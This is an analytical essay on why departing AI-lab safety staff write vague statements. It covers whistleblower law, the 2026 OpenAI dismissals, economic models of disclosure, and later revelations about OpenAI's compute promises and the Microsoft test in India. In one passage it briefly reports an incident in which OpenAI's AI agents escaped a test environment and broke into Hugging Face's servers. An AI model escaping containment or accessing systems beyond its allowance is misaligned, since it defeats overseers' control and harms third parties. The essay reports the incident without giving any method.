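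The list of signatories is some evidence of fear. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name.

Saunders, who signed the letter, suggested that the independent organisation could announce that it had received several confidential concerns and believed a company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue, without giving the details. The statement would still be vague, but it would come from a body that had seen the evidence and had no career at stake.

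OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and would keep engaging with governments and others. It also had a hotline for anonymous concerns. Members of Congress were not satisfied, and the law firm Orrick (2024) reported in August that they had asked Altman to provide information by 22 August about the hotline, the company's non-disparagement provisions, and changes to its safety processes after a rushed product release.

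### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. In 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint about OpenAI with the SEC, then wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, they wanted the agency to enforce its rules "swiftly and aggressively".

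The complaint was about whether staff could talk to regulators, so it could succeed even if every OpenAI model was safe. It was also much narrower than the open letter, whose signatories wanted to be able to warn the public.

Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy of the letter to Gensler, and ABC News quoted him as saying that OpenAI's policies appeared to discourage whistleblowers from speaking up and from receiving the compensation due to them. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, a step that identifies them to the company, and whether OpenAI had granted each request.

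### What California's SB 53 protects

Before 2026, California's whistleblower law protected employees who reported violations of the law, so it was little help to someone worried about an AI risk that no law covered. SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection for reporting some dangers even when the company has broken no rule.

Only a "covered employee" gets this extra protection, which the statute (available on FindLaw) limits to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, though courts may have to decide. Someone in Sharma's job very likely would, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not. The law also excludes contractors, whom labs often hire to attack and test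 models.

The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
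- evade the control of its developer or user

A whistleblower needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists but doesn't have to prove it. LawAI still worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, because it is hard to calculate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause. Leike's complaint that his team was short of computing power would not meet the threshold without evidence of a specific danger.

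The Model K complaint might succeed on other grounds, because any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53 to the government. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the skipped tests were part of such a framework, an employee could report the breach without having to estimate deaths.

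The statute's whistleblower section, which FindLaw also publishes, lets covered employees take their information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. A company may not use a contract to prevent this. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports with directors each quarter.

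The law does not list journalists or the public as recipients of protected reports, and LawAI notes that it does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The section also does not mention former employees. A court might extend it to them, but anyone planning to rely on it would be safer reporting before they resign. Fines for retaliation are at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a large lab, although an employee can also sue.

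### Federal and European rules

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced it in May 2025. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Coons's office describes protection for current and former employees who report to the federal government, including Congress. They could report a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security even if it was not illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that this standard is considerably broader than California's because it doesn't require a danger to be catastrophic.

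The bill is not yet law. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three wider bills before Congress that would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. If one of them passed, whistleblowers would have an obvious federal body to approach, which LawAI says they currently lack.

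The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive already covers people whose jobs have ended. It sometimes protects public disclosure, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or when the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it protects reports of lawbreaking, so it may not protect someone who warns of a danger that involves no breach of EU rules. It is also doubtful whether it would have helped the five main leavers, who worked for American companies.

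### A detailed report and a vague post

These laws make it safer to be specific in private than in public. Suppose a safety researcher in California believes her company's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. While still employed, she can give the Attorney General the model's name, the test results and the names of the managers who ignored those results. If she posts the same information on X, she may breach her confidentiality agreement, and SB 53 gives her no explicit protection. A cautious lawyer might tell her to report everything to the Attorney General, resign, and publish only that she has lost confidence in the company.

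A departing employee may report the specifics to a regulator and post only a vague statement in public. Outsiders who see the post might conclude that she had no specifics to give. They could not distinguish her from a colleague who wrote the same words and had reported nothing to anyone, which limits what they can infer from the missing details. None of the five main departing employees is known to have filed such a report, but the SEC complaint shows that this can happen. In that case, a formal complaint went to the regulator, while the public learned of it through a covering letter.

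A regulator can also do more with the details than most readers could, because it may be able to demand documents and question managers. But LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, so a researcher might report a serious danger and see nothing happen.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Legal protection helps only if staff trust it. That trust came under strain at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, when the company fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The firings became public on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate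 independently.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe any particular violation.

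The researchers disputed this in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

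Wang's account is the easiest to check, since a request to the IT department should have left a record. OpenAI could publish that record or say that none exists. The rest depends on what Korbak told METR and what the policies allowed, and only people with access to the messages can judge that.

The three dismissed researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal were making colleagues "afraid to speak". They had an interest in portraying the company badly, and they didn't say how many colleagues were afraid. Yet the dismissals may lead future leavers to keep their departure statements vague whichever account is true. Staff can be dismissed for criticising the company's approach to safety if the researchers are right, or for mishandling information if OpenAI is right, and in the second case employees who are unsure what they may disclose will share less.

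An earlier case may have had a similar effect. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that she would find it almost impossible to prove retaliation, and that other employees will notice this. Brundage, however, advised colleagues in 2024 that people almost always overestimate how much they would lose by speaking up. He was a senior adviser leaving on good terms, so his own experience may not have been typical.

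The October dismissals can't be the reason any of the five main statements were vague, because all five came earlier. The dismissals are more relevant to interpreting statements published from now on.

### Holding back by choice

Some departing staff could say more but prefer not to. Brundage is the most likely example of someone protecting his influence, since he gave OpenAI's leaders the details he left out of his public post. Leike was much harsher, but he ended by appealing to his former colleagues, who might have been less willing to listen if he had named the people he blamed.

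Publishing details can also be dangerous. A safeguards researcher who explained exactly how to get past a model's protections would be giving instructions to anyone who wanted to misuse it, and describing a weakness that would let a thief copy a model would be dangerous in the same way. That is a reason to leave out the method, but rarely everything else. The researcher could still write that managers had known about a serious weakness since March and had not fixed it. None of the three men, Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage, said in his departure statement that he was withholding details because they were dangerous.

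Finally, there may be no incident to describe. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years working with OpenAI, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he "never once found a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. He admitted that he had mostly dealt with colleagues who cared about safety, so others may have seen worse. A company can also neglect safety without anyone deciding to. If managers approve each new product for a sensible reason and postpone safety research a little every time, a researcher may gradually lose confidence without being able to say when things went wrong. The researcher could still give examples, perhaps a refused request for computing power or a postponed test, but a confidentiality agreement might forbid sharing them.

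## What can be inferred from what a statement leaves out?

Sceptical readers of a vague departure statement tend to assume that the author was free to give details, so they argue that the author would have mentioned anything concrete that had happened. Alarmed readers tend to assume that the author was not free to give details, and conclude that the author must be hiding something terrible.

A contract that forbids someone to describe a disaster usually also forbids them to describe a routine budget meeting. Alarmed readers assume that whatever the author held back is serious, but they can't infer this from silence that such a contract requires.

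Since about 1980, economists have studied a similar problem, in which buyers must decide what to infer when a seller who knows more about a product leaves something out. Their models are simple, but they show how much each argument about an omission depends on its assumptions.

### When silence means there is nothing to show

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie, because buyers can count them later. But the seller can leave a box unlabelled, or write "at least three apples" on it. Grossman argued that buyers should assume an unlabelled box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said so and charged more. Similarly, buyers should read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have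 written seven.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman whose reports may be precise or vague but never false. The buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing information is very unfavourable to the product. The salesman expects this, so he reports everything.

The process is known as unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, so an employer assumes 2.9 for anyone who stays silent. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, which gives the best of them a reason to reveal theirs, and so on until only the worst student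 has nothing to gain.

The same reasoning as for the student would apply to a researcher who has left a frontier lab and wants the public to believe that the company has a serious safety problem, if giving proof took no effort and carried no risk, outsiders could check it, and everyone knew that the researcher had it if it existed. A researcher who could prove that managers skipped an important test would publish the proof, to avoid being mistaken for someone with a weaker case. Researchers who knew of smaller lapses would then have the same reason to publish. The sceptic would be right under these conditions, because only researchers with nothing to show would write just that the company had stopped taking safety seriously.

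Grossman's reasoning also applies to claims that are only partly vague. Brundage called the remaining gaps in OpenAI's readiness substantial, which rules out trivial gaps but sets no upper limit, much like "at least six apples". If he had been free to list the gaps and had wanted to cause alarm, readers should have assumed that they were only just big enough to count as substantial.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one he picked. A short thread on X is similar. If a former employee with no reason to hold back describes three incidents, any others were probably no worse than the mildest of the three, so lack of space is a poor reason to think that the worst incidents were left out.

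### When speaking is costly

Few people who leave frontier labs can reveal proof without putting themselves at risk. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure to the model. For a company, this might be the price of an audit or the advantage a competitor gains from the information. For a departing researcher, it is mainly legal and personal risk.

Suppose the severity of the problem runs from 0 (nothing went wrong) to 1 (the worst that could plausibly have happened). At first outsiders consider every value equally likely, so their average estimate is 0.5. The researcher knows the true value, can prove it, and wants outsiders' estimate to be as high as possible. Giving proof harms the researcher by an amount c, measured on the same scale. If c is 0.2, the researcher will give proof only if doing so raises the estimate by more than 0.2.

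At some severity, T, the researcher is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. If they speak, outsiders believe the severity is T and the researcher loses c, which leaves T − c. If they stay silent, outsiders can tell only that the severity is between 0 and T, so they estimate T/2. The researcher is indifferent when these are equal, so T − c = T/2, or T = 2c. The researcher therefore speaks when the severity exceeds 2c, and after a silence outsiders estimate c.

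| Cost of speaking (c) | The researcher speaks if severity exceeds | Chance of silence | Outsiders' estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | Never speaks | 100% | 0.5 |

In the row where c is 0.2, a researcher who can prove a severity of 0.7 is left with 0.5 after the cost is subtracted, more than the 0.2 they would get by staying silent. One who can prove only 0.3 would be left with 0.1, so they stay silent. The sceptic is partly right, because silence lowers outsiders' estimate from 0.5 to 0.2. But some of the silent researchers know of problems with a severity just below 0.4.

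Once c reaches 0.5, even someone who could prove the worst possible case gains nothing by speaking. Nobody speaks, so outsiders learn nothing from silence and should keep their original estimate of 0.5. In this model, missing details either lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, so they don't justify greater alarm.

That conclusion depends on the cost being the same for every secret. Smith notes that the model is often criticized for this assumption, and it is doubtful for departing staff. A company would probably fight harder over proof of a disaster than over proof of a missed deadline. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a firm's disclosure can provoke someone else to act against it. Better news is more likely to do so, so the firm may reveal only moderately good news.

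Suppose speaking carries a penalty of 0.1 if the severity is 0.8 or less, but nobody dares to reveal anything worse. The researcher then speaks only if the severity is between about 0.54 and 0.8. If the researcher stays silent, outsiders should lower their average estimate of the severity from 0.5 to 0.44, but raise their estimate of the chance that it is above 0.8 from 20% to 27%. The alarmed reader is then partly right, although about three-quarters of silent researchers are still withholding something with a severity below about 0.54.

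Companies also seem to withhold the kind of detail missing from vague departure statements. Smith cites a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and times. They attributed this to reluctance to reveal commercially valuable information. The managers had information, so refusing to give a figure did not mean that none existed.

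### When the author may have no proof

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts even when releasing them wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. His answer, as Smith explains it, is that investors can't be sure a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who knows nothing.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and says nothing after a bad one. Buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one, so they think better of the product than they would if they knew the test had worked.

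A safety researcher might similarly have no proof, whatever is happening at the company. Their job may not have included access to the relevant records, or they may know of a problem only from conversations. Smith notes that the same model covers people who know something but can't credibly convey it. A researcher forbidden to give any details is in much the same position.

Even a small doubt about whether the researcher can prove anything makes a large difference. If the scale still runs from 0 to 1, disclosure is again free, and p is the chance that the researcher can't prove anything, then outsiders' estimate after a silence is √p/(1 + √p). When p is zero, the estimate is zero, as in Grossman's model. It rises to 0.24 when p is only 10%, and to 0.41 when p is 50%. It stays below 0.5 unless the researcher certainly has no proof, so silence remains slightly reassuring.

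Some claims can't be checked, no matter who makes them. Grossman contrasted a label that promises ten oranges with a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which isn't detailed enough to verify. "The company has stopped taking safety seriously" is vague in the same way. If buyers can't check quality and sellers can't offer a guarantee, good and bad sellers look the same. Grossman's solution was a warranty, which costs more to offer on bad goods. A researcher who gives up money to speak may gain credibility in a similar way.

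Specific details don't always make a resignation statement more convincing. If the worst thing a researcher knows is what an executive said in an unrecorded meeting, repeating the remark would add legal risk without adding proof. The executive could deny it, and readers would have to decide whom to believe.

### How likely is a hidden incident?

Readers often have a yes-or-no question, such as whether the author saw a specific serious incident. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities, can help. You start with a prior, the probability you gave the incident before reading the statement. You then estimate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if there was an incident divided by its probability if there wasn't. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of an incident, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

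The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers have left frontier labs and criticised them in public, and 100 of them (10%) saw a specific serious incident. Of the other 900, 70% keep their criticism vague, and the rest give checkable details about something less serious. Of the 100 who saw an incident, 80% are vague if confidentiality stops most of them from describing it, but only 30% if they are free to speak.

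| | Not free to give details | Free to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Saw an incident and wrote vaguely | 80 | 30 |
| Saw no incident and wrote vaguely | 630 | 630 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.14 | 0.43 |
| Chance that a vague author saw an incident | 80 of 710, or 11% | 30 of 660, or 4.5% |

A vague statement raises the estimate only from 10% to 11% if the author wasn't free to give details, but lowers it by more than half if the author was. A reader who considers the two cases equally likely would estimate about 8%.

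The example also slightly favors the alarmed reader, because it assumes that a confidentiality agreement makes only people who saw an incident more likely to be vague. In practice, the agreement would also discourage people who wanted to describe a budget cut. If 80% of them were vague too, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the vagueness would tell readers nothing about incidents.

A vague statement would raise the estimated probability that its writer saw an incident from 10% to 50% only if people who saw one were nine times as likely to write vaguely as people who didn't. Even if 80% of those who saw an incident wrote vaguely, the share among the others would have to be about 9% or less. That is hard to believe, because caution, confidentiality and a gradual loss of trust can all lead someone who saw no incident to write in general terms.

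A reader's prior beliefs about the company matter much more than the statement's vagueness. A reader who thought a scandal was 40% likely before reading a vague statement would end at 43% if the author was not free to speak and 22% if the author was. When two people disagree sharply about whether the same statement conceals a scandal, they probably already disagreed about the company.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for disagreement with the leadership. This time it covers everyone who leaves a safety job, including people who say nothing in public, and the evidence is any public criticism of the company. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 had a serious disagreement with the leadership, and that half of them publish a critical statement, compared with only 3% of the other 700. That makes 150 critics who disagreed and 21 who didn't, so a critical statement would raise the probability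 of serious disagreement from 30% to about 88%.

Criticism of leaders is strong evidence of disagreement with them, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 17, because people seldom criticise leaders they agree with. A statement like Leike's, which reports the disagreement outright, is even better evidence. Vagueness is weaker evidence of an incident, because people who saw no incident often write vaguely too.

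### How well the models fit departing staff

In the disclosure models, the speaker wants to make the strongest possible impression, but many departing staff don't want to maximize alarm. Someone like Brundage, who tried to prevent alarming readings of his post, may leave out a troubling detail because he thinks readers will exaggerate it.

A sceptic who says "they would have told us" assumes that the author was willing to damage the company's reputation. An author who wanted to protect the company would publish evidence that it had behaved well, so if they publish none, a reader applying Grossman's theorem should suspect that things are bad. That inference requires the author to be free to share reassuring evidence, and usually they aren't, because a confidentiality agreement covers good test results as well as bad ones.

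Smith reports that even business managers often volunteer bad news, and that a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found that the standard models couldn't explain how often they do. Some may want to be known as open, and others may fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. A researcher who hopes to work in AI policy for decades might similarly care more about being trusted than about winning one argument.

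Authors may also misjudge how free they are to speak. They decide based on the cost they expect, and Brundage thought they usually overestimate it. Suppose the true cost is 0.1 and outsiders know this, but the researcher fears a cost of 0.3. If the researcher stays silent, outsiders will estimate the severity at 0.1. The researcher expects that estimate and will speak only if the severity exceeds 0.4. The average severity when the researcher stays silent is then 0.2, twice what outsiders believe. So someone who reads the contract carefully and concludes that the author could have spoken may be too quick to dismiss the complaint.

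Outsiders usually don't know the cost either. They can rarely see the contract, and they know little about the author's savings, visa or job prospects. *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs* (Bird, 2018) models a company whose disclosure cost is private. Investors can't tell whether the company is silent because its cost is high or because its profit is low, so they estimate its profit by averaging over the possible costs.

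Suppose that half of departing researchers can speak without penalty and the other half face a penalty of 0.4. If outsiders knew who was in each group, they would estimate the severity of the problem at 0 when a researcher who faced no penalty stayed silent, and at 0.4 when one who faced the penalty did. When they can't tell, they estimate about 0.28 for both. A researcher who faces no penalty can then keep a small problem secret and still leave people fairly worried. Those who face the penalty speak up somewhat more often, starting at a severity of 0.68 instead of 0.8, because outsiders now estimate 0.28 instead of 0.4 if they stay silent.

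An author can reduce this confusion by explaining what constrains them. Bird's companies can't do so, because the market ignores anything they say about their own costs. Readers have reason to be a little wary of "I can't say more" too, since it is easy to write. But a former employee can sometimes publish the relevant contract clause, and the company can confirm that it has released them from it. Addressing the question directly is better still. Coxon told journalists that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so readers don't have to guess at that from what his thread left out.

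### Do readers discount missing details enough?

Experiments suggest that many people are less sceptical than Grossman's buyers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receiving players were not sceptical enough about missing information, at least without repeated feedback.

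Other researchers summarise the earlier evidence similarly. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) describes people as not sceptical enough about what others don't disclose. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports that when only one quality matters and someone withholds it, people remain too optimistic about it.

In these games, the person with the information wants to make a good impression, so readers who are too trusting think too well of a product. When a departing researcher wants to cause concern, the same mistake would make readers think too badly of the company. They would imagine a problem so serious that a researcher who was free to speak would have described it. Readers of departure statements also often never learn what happened, so they get little of the feedback that might correct them.

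People can exploit the same weakness with vague claims. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants profited from disclosing information vaguely, at the expense of less sophisticated readers. The theory, set out in an earlier version of the paper, is that someone who wants to seem better than they are, and whose reader may be naive, will give a range that rules out anything worse than the truth but stays vague at the upper end. Brundage's phrase "substantial gaps" has this form, although he may have chosen it because he couldn't publish the list.

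In another experiment, reported in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that participants whose interests matched the reader's disclosed everything, while the others used vague messages. Departing staff may be vague without meaning to mislead the public, though, because some face legal risks that could silence even a person who shares the public's interests.

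People can also judge an omission harshly. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, by John, Barasz and Norton, describes seven experiments on people who withhold personal information. In one, participants acted as employers and chose between a candidate who admitted to getting an F in school and one who didn't answer. The silent candidate could not have done worse than an F, yet PBS reported that participants chose the one who admitted it 89% of the time. They thought both had probably failed, but they trusted the silent one less.

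This seems to conflict with the finding that people are too trusting, but the situations differ. The employers could see that a candidate had skipped a question, whereas a resignation post has no set questions, so a reader may not notice what is missing. If a journalist asks an author directly whether they saw a dangerous system, refusing to answer may make people trust the author less, even if they also suspect the worst about the company.

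John and colleagues found that the harsh judgments arose when people chose to hide something. A departing employee who shows that a contract prevents them from giving details may therefore avoid some suspicion. People who hid information also did not foresee how badly others would think of them, so some departing staff may be vague without realising that it makes others trust them less.

If readers ignored every resignation statement that lacked specifics, some departing staff might supply the details, but others who could legally say only that they had lost confidence in the company might say nothing. Deversi and colleagues tested a similar rule by requiring participants to be precise if they disclosed anything. The messages became easier to interpret, but fewer people disclosed.

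## What did the 2024 leavers disclose later, and did it match?

Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage all kept talking about OpenAI after resigning, and colleagues told journalists some of what the three had left out. These later disclosures show how accurately a careful reader could have interpreted the resignations at the time. Such a reader would have been sure that Leike and Kokotajlo disagreed with the leadership or distrusted it, and would have thought Leike's team was probably short of computing power. They would have left open whether anyone had broken a promise or seen a dangerous system.

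### How much computing power Leike's team received

Four days after Leike's thread, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the Superalignment team had never received anything close to that share, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set the team's budget each quarter through its normal process, and the allocation was far below 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could request extra capacity between budgets, but executives routinely turned this team down. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

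The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Leike's phrase "over the past few months" fits the majority account better, but on either account he understated the problem in his thread. A reader who took "sometimes" to mean that the team usually had what it needed would have been too optimistic.

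In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, in passages reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's computing power at between 1% and 2%. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

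It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its promise to provide 20% of its existing computing power "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate that, and gave three possible readings.

| Reading of the promise | Due in the first year | Would 1–2% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | No |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | Probably not |
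| 1% or 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 1–2% | Yes |

The middle row is marked "probably" because the promise and the later figure may refer to different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, while the New Yorker's sources spoke of a share of the company's computing power, which was growing. If the total had grown to two and a half times its July 2023 size, 2% of it would equal 5% of the original amount.

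On the last reading, OpenAI could still keep its promise until July 2027. But it dissolved the team in the first year, and if Murati did call the commitment unrealistic, she wasn't planning for OpenAI to deliver most of what it promised in the fourth. The case that OpenAI broke the promise is therefore strong, though it rests mainly on anonymous sources. Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may overlap, so there may be fewer than ten in total.

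At least one former member of the team has made the accusation under his own name. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said in a podcast interview (summarised by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*) that the company had broken the commitment after using it heavily to recruit people. Aschenbrenner disputes OpenAI's reasons for firing him, so he has a grievance, but he was in a good position to know what the company had told recruits.

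The Decoder's conclusion from Leike's thread, that OpenAI had apparently not kept its promise, turned out to be a good guess.

### What Altman and Brockman conceded

Altman's first reply to Leike included the words "he's right we have a lot more to do". Altman agreed only that much work remained, which almost anyone at a frontier lab would accept. He didn't say that Leike was right about the company's priorities or the computing power given to Leike's team.

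Greg Brockman posted the longer reply, which he and Altman both signed, on 18 May. *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, a forum copy by Brockman, contains the full text. Their main points were that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities, that it had been laying the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely, and that the future would be harder than the past. As evidence of the second point, they cited the work that went into releasing GPT-4.

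They came closest to a practical commitment when discussing future releases. They wrote that they were not sure when they would reach their "safety bar", and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) treated this as their answer to the charge that the company was rushing products out. They accepted that safety could delay a product but didn't say that it ever had.

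The reply also suggests what the two sides disagreed about. Leike wanted much more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models. Brockman and Altman stressed "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and learning from experience. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards testing the ones under development. That interpretation is reasonable, although Brockman and Altman also promised research "targeting different timescales" and said they needed to solve scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge.

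Neither reply mentioned the 20%. Grossman's argument about sellers who leave their boxes unlabelled applies better here to OpenAI than to Leike. A confidentiality agreement may have stopped Leike from publishing his team's budget, but OpenAI was free to publish it. If the team had received its full share, publishing the percentage would have refuted much of the criticism. A reader in May 2024 could reasonably have become more suspicious when OpenAI didn't do so, but not certain, because companies dislike revealing how they use their chips and may not want a public argument with a respected former colleague.

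### Kokotajlo's reasons

On 4 June 2024, the day the open letter on the right to warn came out, Kokotajlo posted a fuller explanation on X, which thezvi's June article reproduces. He said he had joined OpenAI hoping that it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that the company "never made this pivot" and people started resigning when they realised this.

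He also told the New York Times that in 2023 he had told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources on guarding against AI's risks. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed. This account includes an approximate date, a named person and a clear request, so it is far more specific than his profile sentence. Outsiders still can't confirm it without a record of the conversation or Altman's own version. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied to the newspaper only in general terms.

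Goldman (2024) interviewed him that August for *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said he had begun to consider leaving before the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, and that the removal of three safety-focused directors afterwards "sort of sealed the deal". He felt Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power since then, but admitted he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes.

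These accounts fit the words "slowly" and "gradually" that he had used in May. He had waited for a change of direction, asked the chief executive for it, and watched the board lose the directors he thought most likely to insist on it. A reader who took his original sentence literally, as a loss of trust in the leadership, would have been right, and nothing in the later interviews supports the idea that a single terrible discovery led him to leave.

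### The Microsoft test in India

Kokotajlo's most checkable claim, made to the New York Times, was that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. The board's job was to review powerful models before release. He also said some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In a description of its safety policies, Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

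Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. On the day the article came out, Platformer called the claim about the tests Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" in it and said readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. That was a fair judgement at the time, because Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues believed and the company that ran the tests said they were wrong.

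Microsoft later reversed its position and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates the reversal to after the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, though it may have come earlier. The New Yorker also reported that an employee had asked Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said "it just was kind of completely ignored".

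Microsoft's claim that the board reviewed GPT-4 can also be true. The board could have approved the finished model in 2023 after Microsoft had tried out an early version without asking, skipping a review that was supposed to come first.

It is less clear what OpenAI did wrong. According to Madhyamam Online, OpenAI had advised against the test, but its leaders did not know about the test at the time. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the advice came from more junior staff. Either way, Microsoft ran the test, and the complaint against OpenAI's leaders is that they failed to tell their board or treat the breach as serious. According to CryptoRank, which reported testimony from Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI, the Indian test was one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman, although the model posed no major risk.

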